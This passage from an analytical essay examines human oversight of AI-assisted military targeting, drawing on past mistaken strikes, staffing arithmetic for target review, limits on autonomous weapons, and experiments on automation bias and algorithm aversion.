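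Many military systems now use general-purpose models from private companies, and SIPRI's report questions whether their developers can foresee where an army will use them. Someone in the army therefore has to retest the software with recent local data. Until then, an operator should not assume that the supplier's error rates hold in her district.

### Ordinary conduct that looks hostile

An operator cannot learn from good test results how to interpret a man leaving home before dawn with a rifle. In two American air strikes in Afghanistan, human observers badly misread ordinary life, mostly from watching video.

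On 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was searching the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, while three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians drove through the area in the dark. A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida and the team on the ground were among those who tracked the vehicles for more than four hours, according to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011). Helicopters then attacked, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12 others, according to *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010).

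*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, draws on the inquiry's file. When the infrared camera showed a cold spot on each passenger's chest, the pilot said that men there hid weapons in their clothes. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, as devout Muslims do everywhere, the camera operator said this was what the Taliban did. The air controller with the ground team believed that anyone who owned a vehicle in such a poor area was either Taliban or had their support. Later, when the passengers got out and the crew saw no rifles, the crew assumed the passengers had left them in the vehicles.

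The children's reported ages rose as the night went on. The screeners reported one child and then two. The camera operator doubted that children would be out so late, and the pilot passed the report on as two "possible" children. Two hours later the crew was describing them as in their early teens, and the count then fell to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. According to Type Investigations (2013), an Air Force general who investigated the strike wrote that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents to be "transformed into military aged males". The crew also reported no women in the vehicles, when there were several.

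The second-in-command had been relying on the Afghan forces working with the team to notice what he could not, but the Afghans' local knowledge made things worse. They said that nobody came down from there at night with headlights on, and that they had seen the Taliban send reinforcements that way before.

The best clue that the vehicles were not a threat was that they were moving away from the soldiers, which an operator could see without knowing Afghan customs. They were six or seven kilometres from the nearest soldiers when the people in them stopped to pray, and about eleven kilometres away an hour later. A screener in Florida who was following them on a digital map told the crew that they seemed to be leaving and were too far away to outflank anyone. The crew did not pass this on to the ground team. The pilot later said that he had been making the safest calls for the troops, which helps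 to explain why every doubt counted against the people in the vehicles.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan concluded that the crew had ignored or downplayed information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force, and that poorly functioning command posts had not given the ground commander the analysis he needed. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

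The other strike took place in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at the airport killed 13 Americans. US forces had intelligence that a white Toyota Corolla was carrying explosives, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). They followed one, driven by aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, for eight hours. The Intercept (2021) reports that he seems to have looked like a threat because he picked up a laptop bag and drove a Corolla, a common car in Afghanistan. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Three of the children were aged two or three, according to CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war.

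Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the inquiry, found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Said also warned against drawing wider lessons from a "very unique" strike, a view that Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises as too narrow. The Uruzgan strike supports this criticism. It happened eleven years earlier, in a remote valley instead of a capital city, and involved different people, but they too expected an attack and read ordinary conduct as preparation for one. But both strikes are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often observers make such mistakes.

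In both cases, the observers seem to have had little idea how common each suspicious sign was among people who were not fighters. A sign is evidence of membership only if members show it more often than civilians do. In the invented city where 2 per cent of people are members, suppose that 80 per cent of members carry a prepaid phone. If 10 per cent of civilians carry one too, having such a phone raises the chance that someone is a member from 2 to 14 per cent. If 60 per cent of civilians carry one, the chance rises only to 2.6 per cent. An analyst could watch a suspect for a week without learning which figure is right, because that depends on how many civilians carry prepaid phones.

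Official guidance now addresses some of the ways civilian behaviour can be mistaken for a threat. A US Army manual warns that a person working at night may be a farmer avoiding the heat rather than someone planting a bomb, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Avoiding Civilian Casualties*. Bruun and Bo also mention hunts and festivities where men carry rifles.

| What an observer sees | Hostile reading | Ordinary explanation |
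|---|---|---|
| A group of men with rifles | A unit on the move | A hunt or a festival |
| People gathering at a building | A command post | Worship or a funeral |
| A man at a fighter's funeral | A comrade | A cousin or a neighbour |
| One phone that calls dozens of people | An organiser | A phone that a household or a shop shares |
| Men travelling with no women in view | Fighters | Labourers, or a family whose women stay in the car |
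| No response to a shouted order | Defiance | Deafness |

### How a misreading becomes a label

Software could preserve mistakes like these long after people made them. If a contractor had used the Uruzgan video to train a program to recognise fighters, and had taken the labels from what the drone crew said, the adolescents would have been labelled as men of military age and praying at dawn as something fighters do. If the contractor had used the screeners' messages instead, the same frames would have been labelled "child". An operator looking at the program's output could not tell which labels it had learned from.

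The mistake would also be harder to challenge. The screeners could dispute what the crew saw because they were watching the same video and knew the crew was guessing. A label in a training set usually doesn't record such doubt, and the program applies what it learned to every convoy it processes.

Bode and Bhila point to research suggesting that people can adopt a program's bias and keep it after they stop using the program. An army could therefore withdraw a faulty system and still have analysts who share its bias. This is one reason Bode (2024) argues in *Falling under the radar* that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one, and that technical solutions alone will not remove it.

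Some campaigners conclude that armies should not use AI at all. Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* argues that the harms are well known while the benefits are only asserted. The Uruzgan strike weakens this argument a little, because people misread that convoy without AI, and a simple program that displayed its growing distance from the troops might have saved it. Still, the crew's mistake killed people in one convoy, while the same mistake in a training set could endanger everyone who prays by the roadside at dawn.

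The legal consequences are clearer for the person using the software. According to SIPRI's report, someone who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or taking further steps to verify the target breaches the duty to take precautions. The law of war also forbids "adverse distinction", or discrimination based on race, sex, religion and similar traits. That rule protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but states have not settled whether it also applies to choosing targets.

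### What to expect of the operator, the screen and the specialist

SIPRI's report leaves open whether spotting bias would overburden people in a fast operation. It would certainly overburden Hale if she had to do it all herself, but an army can make the task manageable by dividing it among several people.

Operators should memorize only what stays the same from case to case. They should know that a score is not a probability unless someone has checked it, and roughly what share of the current list is wrong. They should know which groups the software most often gets wrong, which conditions nobody has tested, and whom to call when a case is unclear. All this would fit on a card, and an instructor could test it in ten minutes. Training should also cover automation bias, but knowing about it may not be enough to prevent it.

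Nobody can remember the details of 120 people, so the screen has to supply them. For each person, it should show:

- which signs raised the score, and how common each one is among local civilians
- the date of every record, including the last time anyone confirmed the address
- the share wrongly flagged among people like him, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it
- any evidence that he is a civilian, such as a job at a clinic, and any disagreement among analysts
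- which evidence comes from a source that the software did not use.

The last item can matter more than the score. In the invented city with 2 per cent members, suppose that informants correctly name 80 per cent of members and wrongly name 5 per cent of civilians, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the army lists only people whom the software flags and an informant names, the list shrinks to 1,440 members and 49 civilians, so about 3 per cent of it is wrong. But if the informants are only repeating names from the army's own phone analysis, requiring an informant removes almost nobody. An operator cannot tell which is the case unless she knows where each piece of evidence came from.

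Engineers have to check the labels and intelligence staff have to estimate the base rate, because an operator shouldn't have to do either during a shift. The operator also needs someone who knows the district to explain what local conduct means. The army should question that adviser carefully, because local advisers can share everyone else's expectations. The Afghan forces at Khod, for example, were also expecting an attack. An adviser is more likely to be useful if the army asks before revealing the score, and asks how many people in the district do a certain thing instead of whether it looks suspicious. A second adviser from a different background would help expose mistakes that come from one person's loyalties or fears.

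This need not slow everything down. If 15 of Hale's 120 names belonged to groups that the software often gets wrong, and an adviser spent 20 minutes on each name, the work would take the adviser five hours per shift. Hale could deal with the other 105 in the meantime, although five minutes for each would still be too little to read a file.

However, SIPRI's report notes that collecting data that represents a local population well may require more surveillance of it. An army that recorded how every family in a district used their phones might make fewer mistakes about them, but the families would have good reason to worry about what else the army did with the records. Asking an adviser how many people carry prepaid phones is less intrusive than collecting everyone's call history, and for many questions it may be good enough.

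### Does the operator have to understand the model?

One objection is that none of this can work because nobody understands the software. According to SIPRI's report, some technical experts think military systems based on machine learning cannot be audited well enough. If the engineers cannot explain why a model gave a man a high score, a lieutenant cannot either, and it may seem unfair to hold her responsible for relying on it.

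An operator can use a targeting score responsibly without being able to explain it. A police dog handler cannot explain how her dog recognises explosives, but when it signals, officers search the bag. An operator could likewise treat a score as a reason to investigate someone, if she knew how often the software was wrong about similar people in similar places.

Armies may find it much harder than dog handlers to build a reliable record of errors. Officers who search a bag soon learn whether the dog was right. After a strike, it may be impossible to establish whether the dead man was a fighter, and the army may not try. Type Investigations reports that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan claimed it had never targeted and killed a man of military age who later turned out not to be an insurgent. If an army assumes that every dead man was a fighter until someone proves otherwise, even a program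 that picked men at random would have an almost perfect record. A useful record has to come from independent checks on people who are still alive.

Opacity also makes it hard to tell which conditions are similar. Testers may match the terrain and the season while the model depends on something else. One network, for example, told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Repeated local tests reduce this danger but do not remove it, so an operator should rely less on the score whenever anything important has changed.

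A supplier's secrecy is a different problem, because people can choose to end it. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many others would insist on this. Operators' ignorance of the data may excuse them, but it does not excuse an official who accepted the supplier's refusal knowing that they would have to work without that information.

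Even an excellent error record would not justify killing someone on the score alone when there was time to find out more. The operator should have at least one reason she could explain without mentioning the score, such as recent video of the person loading rockets onto a truck. With that and a sound error record, she could answer for her decision without knowing how the model works. If she has only the score, she should reject the name or pass it to someone with time to investigate.

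## Can anyone intervene when there is little time?

An operator can pass a doubtful name to someone with more time only if the attack can wait. Sometimes it can't, because a missile is already flying toward the operator's ship. Often it could, but a commander wants the list cleared by evening. Amoroso and colleagues call a shortage of time *inherent* if the threat imposes it and *induced* if a force creates it by its own choice of pace. Requiring a reviewer to clear a set number of names in a shift creates an induced shortage, because someone in the force chooses that number.

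Many cases involve both kinds of time pressure. The missile's flight time is fixed, but a commander chose where to send the ship, and others chose what its crew could see and who they could call.

### Nuclear early warning

A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. In that time, staff must detect the launch and judge whether it is real, and a leader must decide how to respond. The major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make the final decision, but they have not ruled out using AI to recognise launches. Supporters of this use hope that faster detection would give the leader more time to think.

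Amoroso and colleagues doubt that anyone can intervene when there is little time. Tests can show how often the software is right, but not whether a particular output is right. A single false alarm could start a nuclear war, so staff would have to check every alarm. Checking may be slow, because the software can make mistakes that no person would make, and staff often cannot see what led to an output. Suppose software cuts detection from eight minutes to one. The leader gains four minutes if staff need three to rule out a mistake, but loses three if they need ten.

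Older warning systems need checking too. In November 1979, a training scenario on a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, made its screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, found no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes, before working out what had gone wrong with the computer. AI would add delay only if its alarms took longer to check than those of the system it replaced. That is likely if staff have to understand why the AI raised the alarm, and less likely if they can compare the alarm with data from a separate sensor. Nobody should promise a leader extra minutes before timing both the detection and the check.

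The check is essential because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false. Even if the software has a tiny error rate, its next peacetime warning will probably be false too.

Governments also help to create the deadline. A country that plans to fire its missiles before an enemy can destroy them has to decide while the enemy's missiles are in flight, whereas one with submarines that would survive the attack can wait to see whether anything explodes. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin announced a bill under which only the president could make the nuclear decision, Good Morning America reports. The bill would settle who has the authority, but a president with six minutes and an alarm that nobody can explain would lack the knowledge and time to decide well. Whoever adopted the plan to fire before the missiles could be destroyed would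 share responsibility for that.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The plane appeared on the ship's radar at 10.17, and the crew began sending warnings two minutes later, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. At 10.24 the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

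The official American inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot, while he was also directing the gun battle. His crew told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, but the ship's combat system had recorded the plane climbing. The plane was at 10,000 feet and inside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crew members also remembered a Mode II identification signal, which only military aircraft send. Every console had shown Mode III, which civilian aircraft also send, Snopes reports.

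The crew apparently didn't mean to overrule the system. Fogarty thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part, because people who expected an attack interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. The equipment made this easier because it showed altitude as a number on a small display, so someone had to compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing.

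Rogers tried to use the time he had. He had planned to fire when the plane was 20 nautical miles away, but waited until it was about half that distance away. The crew made seven radio calls on emergency frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies, where a civilian pilot would have been most likely to answer. Whether the crew could use those frequencies depended on radios and procedures that other people had chosen long before.

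The inquiry declined to blame the captain and crew, and the defense secretary had one officer's administrative censure withdrawn. That leniency is defensible for what they did in the last four minutes. But Rogers had pursued the gunboats, and American officials later acknowledged that the ship was inside Iranian waters when it fired, so his own decisions caused some of the time pressure. The case also shows the value of recordings, because the first official account repeated the crew's mistaken claims that the plane was diving and outside its corridor until the ship's data showed otherwise.

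### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who acted against a correct reading, crews of the Patriot air-defence system trusted incorrect readings during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The screen showed the symbol for a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was attacking them. The plane did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board. On 2 April, the system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot.

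Fox News reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which would make up about 18 per cent of the 11 objects they destroyed. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that same percentage unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. Relying on the software makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when nobody could examine each object. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly planes. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the first 30 days, with 60 Patriot units in the area, so the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system misidentified one observation in a million, two million observations would produce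 two mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 86 per cent. Planners could have calculated this risk before the war, but a crew cannot do so in a minute.

The board thought crews should have had more say in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. By 2003, this might not have helped much without retraining. According to an Army briefing reported by Government Executive, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

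The British inquiry also found causes that predated the minute the crew had to decide. The software's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles covered missile types from all over the world and should have been much tighter for Iraq. The battery had poor links to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. The crew had no way of knowing this, and waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile. People higher up had known of the danger for much longer. The board said the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

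More trust in the system might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot incidents more likely. Both crews needed a fast way to reach someone with other information, such as an air traffic controller or a headquarters that was following friendly flights, and someone had to arrange that link before the emergency.

### Who sets the pace of planned strikes?

Most planned strikes involve nothing like a missile's flight time, because a bridge or a barracks will still be there tomorrow. The average time a reviewer can give each proposal then depends on three numbers:

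minutes per proposal = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ proposals

With eight-hour shifts, the staffing works out as follows.

| Proposals a day | Time for each | Total review time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours | 7 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes | 1 |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

One source said that checks in Gaza took 20 seconds each. At that rate, one person could approve 1,000 proposals in about five and a half hours. Proper checking takes more people than the table suggests, because nobody can concentrate for eight hours without a break. If each reviewer checks targets for six hours a shift, 100 proposals need nine people and 1,000 need 84. Proposals also arrive unevenly. If 40 came in at once, seven reviewers would need nearly three hours to check them.

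A commander with too few reviewers can find more, accept fewer proposals or shorten the checks. Money is rarely the obstacle. A Tomahawk costs about $2 million, which would employ 20 analysts for a year at $100,000 each. Trained analysts are harder to find at short notice, so some of the responsibility lies with whoever planned the force's staffing months or years earlier. But the commander can still slow the flow of targets to a pace her staff can check.

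The war with Iran shows how such choices are made in practice. By mid-April 2026, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). That is nearly 300 a day. Checking each one for two hours would have taken more than 70 reviewers, or fewer if staff had cleared many of the targets before the war. Just Security reports that by the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for the related work of reducing civilian harm, many of them working inside the targeting cycle.

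Before the war, defense secretary Pete Hegseth cut such staff at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, by more than 90 per cent, according to a letter by eleven Democratic senators described in The Standing's *Senate Democrats open investigation into Hegseth's dismantling of the military's civilian-harm protection* (2026). The senators are his political opponents, but Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general also found that the department had started shutting down the harm-reduction programme although the law required it to continue. Nobody has shown that the cuts caused a particular mistaken strike, but if a shortage of these staff shortened the checks, Hegseth is partly responsible for that shortage.

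### Is haste an excuse?

Human Rights Watch argues that self-imposed haste is no excuse, but it cites legal scholarship for this view, not a court ruling. International law does take a similar approach elsewhere, since a state cannot plead necessity for breaking an obligation if it helped to create the emergency.

The argument applies more to the commander than to the operator. A lieutenant with five minutes for each name may have done everything feasible for her, even though the officer who set that limit has not. The argument doesn't make all haste unlawful, because feasibility depends partly on military needs. But a commander who hurries has to be able to say what she would have lost by waiting.

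Delaying a strike to check the target can sometimes lead to more deaths than striking immediately. Suppose three people at a launcher appear to be a rocket crew who will fire at a town in ten minutes and kill about four people. There is a 10 per cent chance that the three are civilians, and confirming who they are would take 20 minutes. An immediate strike would kill an average of 0.3 civilians by mistake, while waiting would lead to an average of 3.6 deaths in the town. Cases like this are a reason to welcome software that finds launchers sooner, because staff would then have longer to check.

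The broader case for faster targeting is that a force gains an advantage if it can observe, decide and act faster than its enemy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts this point. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that US Central Command had cut the time it takes to coordinate its targeting from weeks to hours. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led that command, favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

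These are good reasons to gather and share information quickly, but weaker reasons to decide quickly, except when a target is about to do harm or disappear. Amoroso and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind is already shaping military doctrine. An enemy with faster software may well leave a force less time to deal with moving launchers, but not less time to check whether a building is a school.

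Advocates also suggest that staff could spend the time AI saves on "tactical patience", meaning deliberately waiting and watching before a strike. Stewart and Hinds, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, think this is too simple. Staff come to understand a situation by working through the earlier steps, so planners who receive a finished plan may understand it less well. Some information also can't be collected faster because observers have to watch people's daily routines as they happen, for example to learn when children come home from school.

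After the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, the head of Central Command said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to study people's routines. Software that searched older video of the city would not have solved this, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around. The fear of another bombing was real, so at least some of the time pressure was unavoidable. When a force can wait, it can also warn civilians and give them time to take shelter or leave.

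Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, and speed was one of their concerns, according to Oliverio. They apparently spoke at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses included people from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International USA and the Carnegie Endowment. Hegseth had already given the Pentagon's answer to such worries, telling senators that "humans make decisions", CNN reports. That doesn't answer the objection, because a person who approves a name in 20 seconds has also made a decision.

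A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Unless commanders allowed enough time to consult that source, the check would become a formality.

### Limits set in advance

When nobody can examine each target, people can still decide beforehand what a system may attack and when it must stop. Amoroso and colleagues draw on a 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which calls for limits on the duration, scope and scale of an autonomous weapon's use. Imagine that Commander Reyes is using such a weapon to protect a port from missiles. She sets five limits:

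- *Area*: it may fire only into a sector of sky that no civilian air route crosses.
- *Duration*: it may operate for two hours, while ships unload.
- *Target type*: it may engage only objects flying much faster than any airliner.
- *Number of attacks*: after four engagements, she must approve any more.
- *Stop rule*: it must cease fire if a friendly aircraft enters the sector, if it loses contact with headquarters, or if it fires at something staff cannot explain.

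Each limit protects against a different failure. The two-hour limit keeps the weapon from running long after Reyes checked the air routes. The limit of four lets a hidden fault cause at most four mistaken attacks before a person has to look into it. The stop rule prompts someone to act on a warning sign even if neither of the other limits has been reached.

Reyes is then responsible for the limits, including any mistakes that better limits would have prevented. If the sector contains a daily passenger route, she is to blame for not checking the flight schedule. If a sensor fault makes a slow plane look like a fast missile, and testers knew of the fault but did not tell her, most of the blame is theirs. An operator with four seconds to react is not to blame in either case, but an operator who was assigned to watch for friendly aircraft and ignored one would be.

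In 2003, ten days passed between the loss of the Tornado and the death of the F/A-18 pilot. A stop rule would have required a named officer to decide, once the Tornado was lost, what had to change before the batteries fired again. The rule might not have saved the pilot, because the system misclassified the two planes as different kinds of missile.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires these weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions. The directive does not cover purely advisory software, but a commander could set similar limits for a target list, such as one district, three days and 200 names.

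But limits of this kind cannot replace checks on each person. A system can tell most missiles from airliners by their speed, but a civilian and a fighter can live in the same building and use the same kind of phone. Limiting the list to certain districts or dates would not keep every civilian off it. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that military autonomy is moving beyond narrow defensive uses into ground operations and cities, where limits set in advance protect civilians much less.

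### Caps, pauses and cancelled strikes

For strikes that can wait, an army could set the pace of targeting in its rules. There seems to be no public trial of such rules in a targeting unit, and experiments under time limits can only partly show whether they would work. The case for them therefore rests mainly on predictions of how reviewers and commanders would respond.

One rule would cap the number of names each reviewer receives. At 30 minutes per name, an eight-hour shift allows 16, so Lieutenant Hale's major could not have given her all 120 names and would have needed more reviewers to check them. Capping only approvals would be weaker, because she might still have to rush through a hundred other names to find 16 to approve. Neither cap would ensure that she uses the time, since she could approve 16 names in the first ten minutes. The army would also have to stop the major from meeting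 a higher target by adding untrained reviewers, because that would satisfy the cap without improving the checks.

Another rule would require a pause in high-risk cases. Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow down high-stakes decisions. Locking the approve button for ten minutes would do little if the reviewer just waited, so the reviewer should have a task during each pause, such as getting a new image or calling someone who knows the district.

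The army also has to choose carefully what triggers a pause. A pause for every strike near a school might not have helped at Minab, because an outdated file would not have shown the school. A pause for any target whose latest image was more than a year old would have flagged such a file. But if there are too many triggers, reviewers will see warnings on every name and learn to click past them.

An army also has to decide what happens when time runs out. By default, it should cancel a planned strike unless someone has approved it after a proper check, because it can usually try again later but cannot undo a mistaken strike. Air defence is harder. If an incoming object is clearly a missile heading for a crowded ship, holding fire could kill the crew, so a commander may reasonably let the system fire within limits she has already set. If the object might be an airliner, the default should depend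 on how likely it is that firing or holding fire would be a mistake, and how many people each mistake could kill.

Cancelling proposals by default can make reviewers rush. If they get into trouble for letting proposals lapse, they will approve whatever remains in the last minutes of a shift, so lapsed proposals should not count against them. The software also should not put a lapsed name back in the queue every hour without new evidence, because a tired reviewer will eventually accept it.

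## Do human checks catch the machine's mistakes?

Giving reviewers more time protects civilians only if they use it to find mistakes. Automation bias can lead them to accept wrong proposals, but they can also reject right ones because they trust the software too little, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Any test of human checking has to measure both kinds of error. On a list of 800 fighters and 89 civilians, a reviewer who rejected 30 per cent of the names at random would remove about 27 civilians and 240 fighters. She would catch 30 per cent of the mistakes without showing any ability to tell civilians from fighters.

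Patriot crews trusted incorrect readings, while the crew of the *Vincennes* acted against a correct one. These accidents show that both failures happen, but measuring how often they happen requires experiments.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had been to university.

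Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

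| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate of following, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates measure automation bias better because they exclude rounds in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The plausible range is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the cadets seem to have been harder to mislead.

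The 44 per cent figure is probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion, because it seems to include cadets who had no reason to change their answer. The 516 rounds are close to the number one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified a plane and then received matching advice would apparently count as having rejected right advice. If the advice was right in half the rounds, cadets kept their first answer in about 89 per cent of those rounds, and most of these answers were probably already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

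Automation bias may not have been the main reason that wrong advice went uncorrected. Even a reviewer who never defers to a machine can't correct its mistakes if she can't do the task herself. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they would have ended with the wrong answer in about 31 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice. In 8 per cent they gave up a right answer to follow the software, and in the other 23 per cent they would have made the same mistake themselves. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the share of their own mistakes was probably higher than 23 per cent.

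The cadets also seem to have considered how well the adviser had been tested, which ought to affect trust. Across all the rounds, they changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

These findings do not give an error rate for real targeting. Identifying an aircraft by its tail is much simpler than judging whether a man belongs to an armed group. The cadets were playing for a tiny amount of course credit, and none had a superior who wanted more approvals. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. ChatGPT was released in the three years between the samples, which may have changed how people respond to AI advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice something the software has missed.

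### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 people in the comparison group came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

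If the pattern holds for reviewers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to defer to it. But the experiment did not test the effect of a course, because it compared people who already differed in how much they knew about AI. Few of them knew a great deal, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI completely correctly. The percentages for changed answers include changes from wrong to right, so a rise from 20 to 25 per cent shows more reliance on the software but not necessarily too much.

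The West Point results do not show whether knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They knew much more about AI than the comparison group, but in the adjusted analysis, this knowledge did not predict who would follow wrong advice. That analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger study. The cadets' advantage could also have come from military training, or from whatever leads people to apply to West Point.

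### Soldiers who distrusted the software

The experiments closest to real targeting involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and asked the participants whether to approve strikes. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, particularly if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias and that legal scholars have too often assumed it without testing for it.

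This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a person. But the study compared how willing people were to approve strikes, and a soldier can distrust software without being able to tell which of its proposals are wrong. Soldiers could also trust human analysts too much and software slightly less, which would look like algorithm aversion even if they accepted too many proposals from both. Shereshevsky himself calls for caution about a single study with clear limitations.

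Participants' feelings about the enemy may also have mattered. In a comment on Schneier's blog post about the experiments, *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader of the full paper wrote that vengeful participants approved more strikes. If so, a reviewer may approve a wrong proposal because she wants to hit the enemy, whatever she thinks of the software.

In an Australian experiment, trainee officers mostly ignored labels like those of object-recognition software, even when the labels were right. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 81 trainees short videos of a person approaching friendly soldiers and had them decide, as remote gunners, whether to shoot. Some videos had labels, which could be right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no significant difference to how often the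 trainees chose correctly.

Some of the trainees' own mistakes were serious. In one set of videos, the person carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the video was clear and the label was wrong, trainees correctly shot a uniformed person with a rifle 94 per cent of the time but correctly spared one with a camera only 32 per cent of the time. Correct labels did not detectably improve these rates, although trainees could have avoided the mistakes by following them.

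This experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the trainees had been told the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to disregard all of them. The result also may not extend to reviewers looking at a score and a name, because they often have nothing to check the label against, while a gunner with video can see the person.

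### When people do defer

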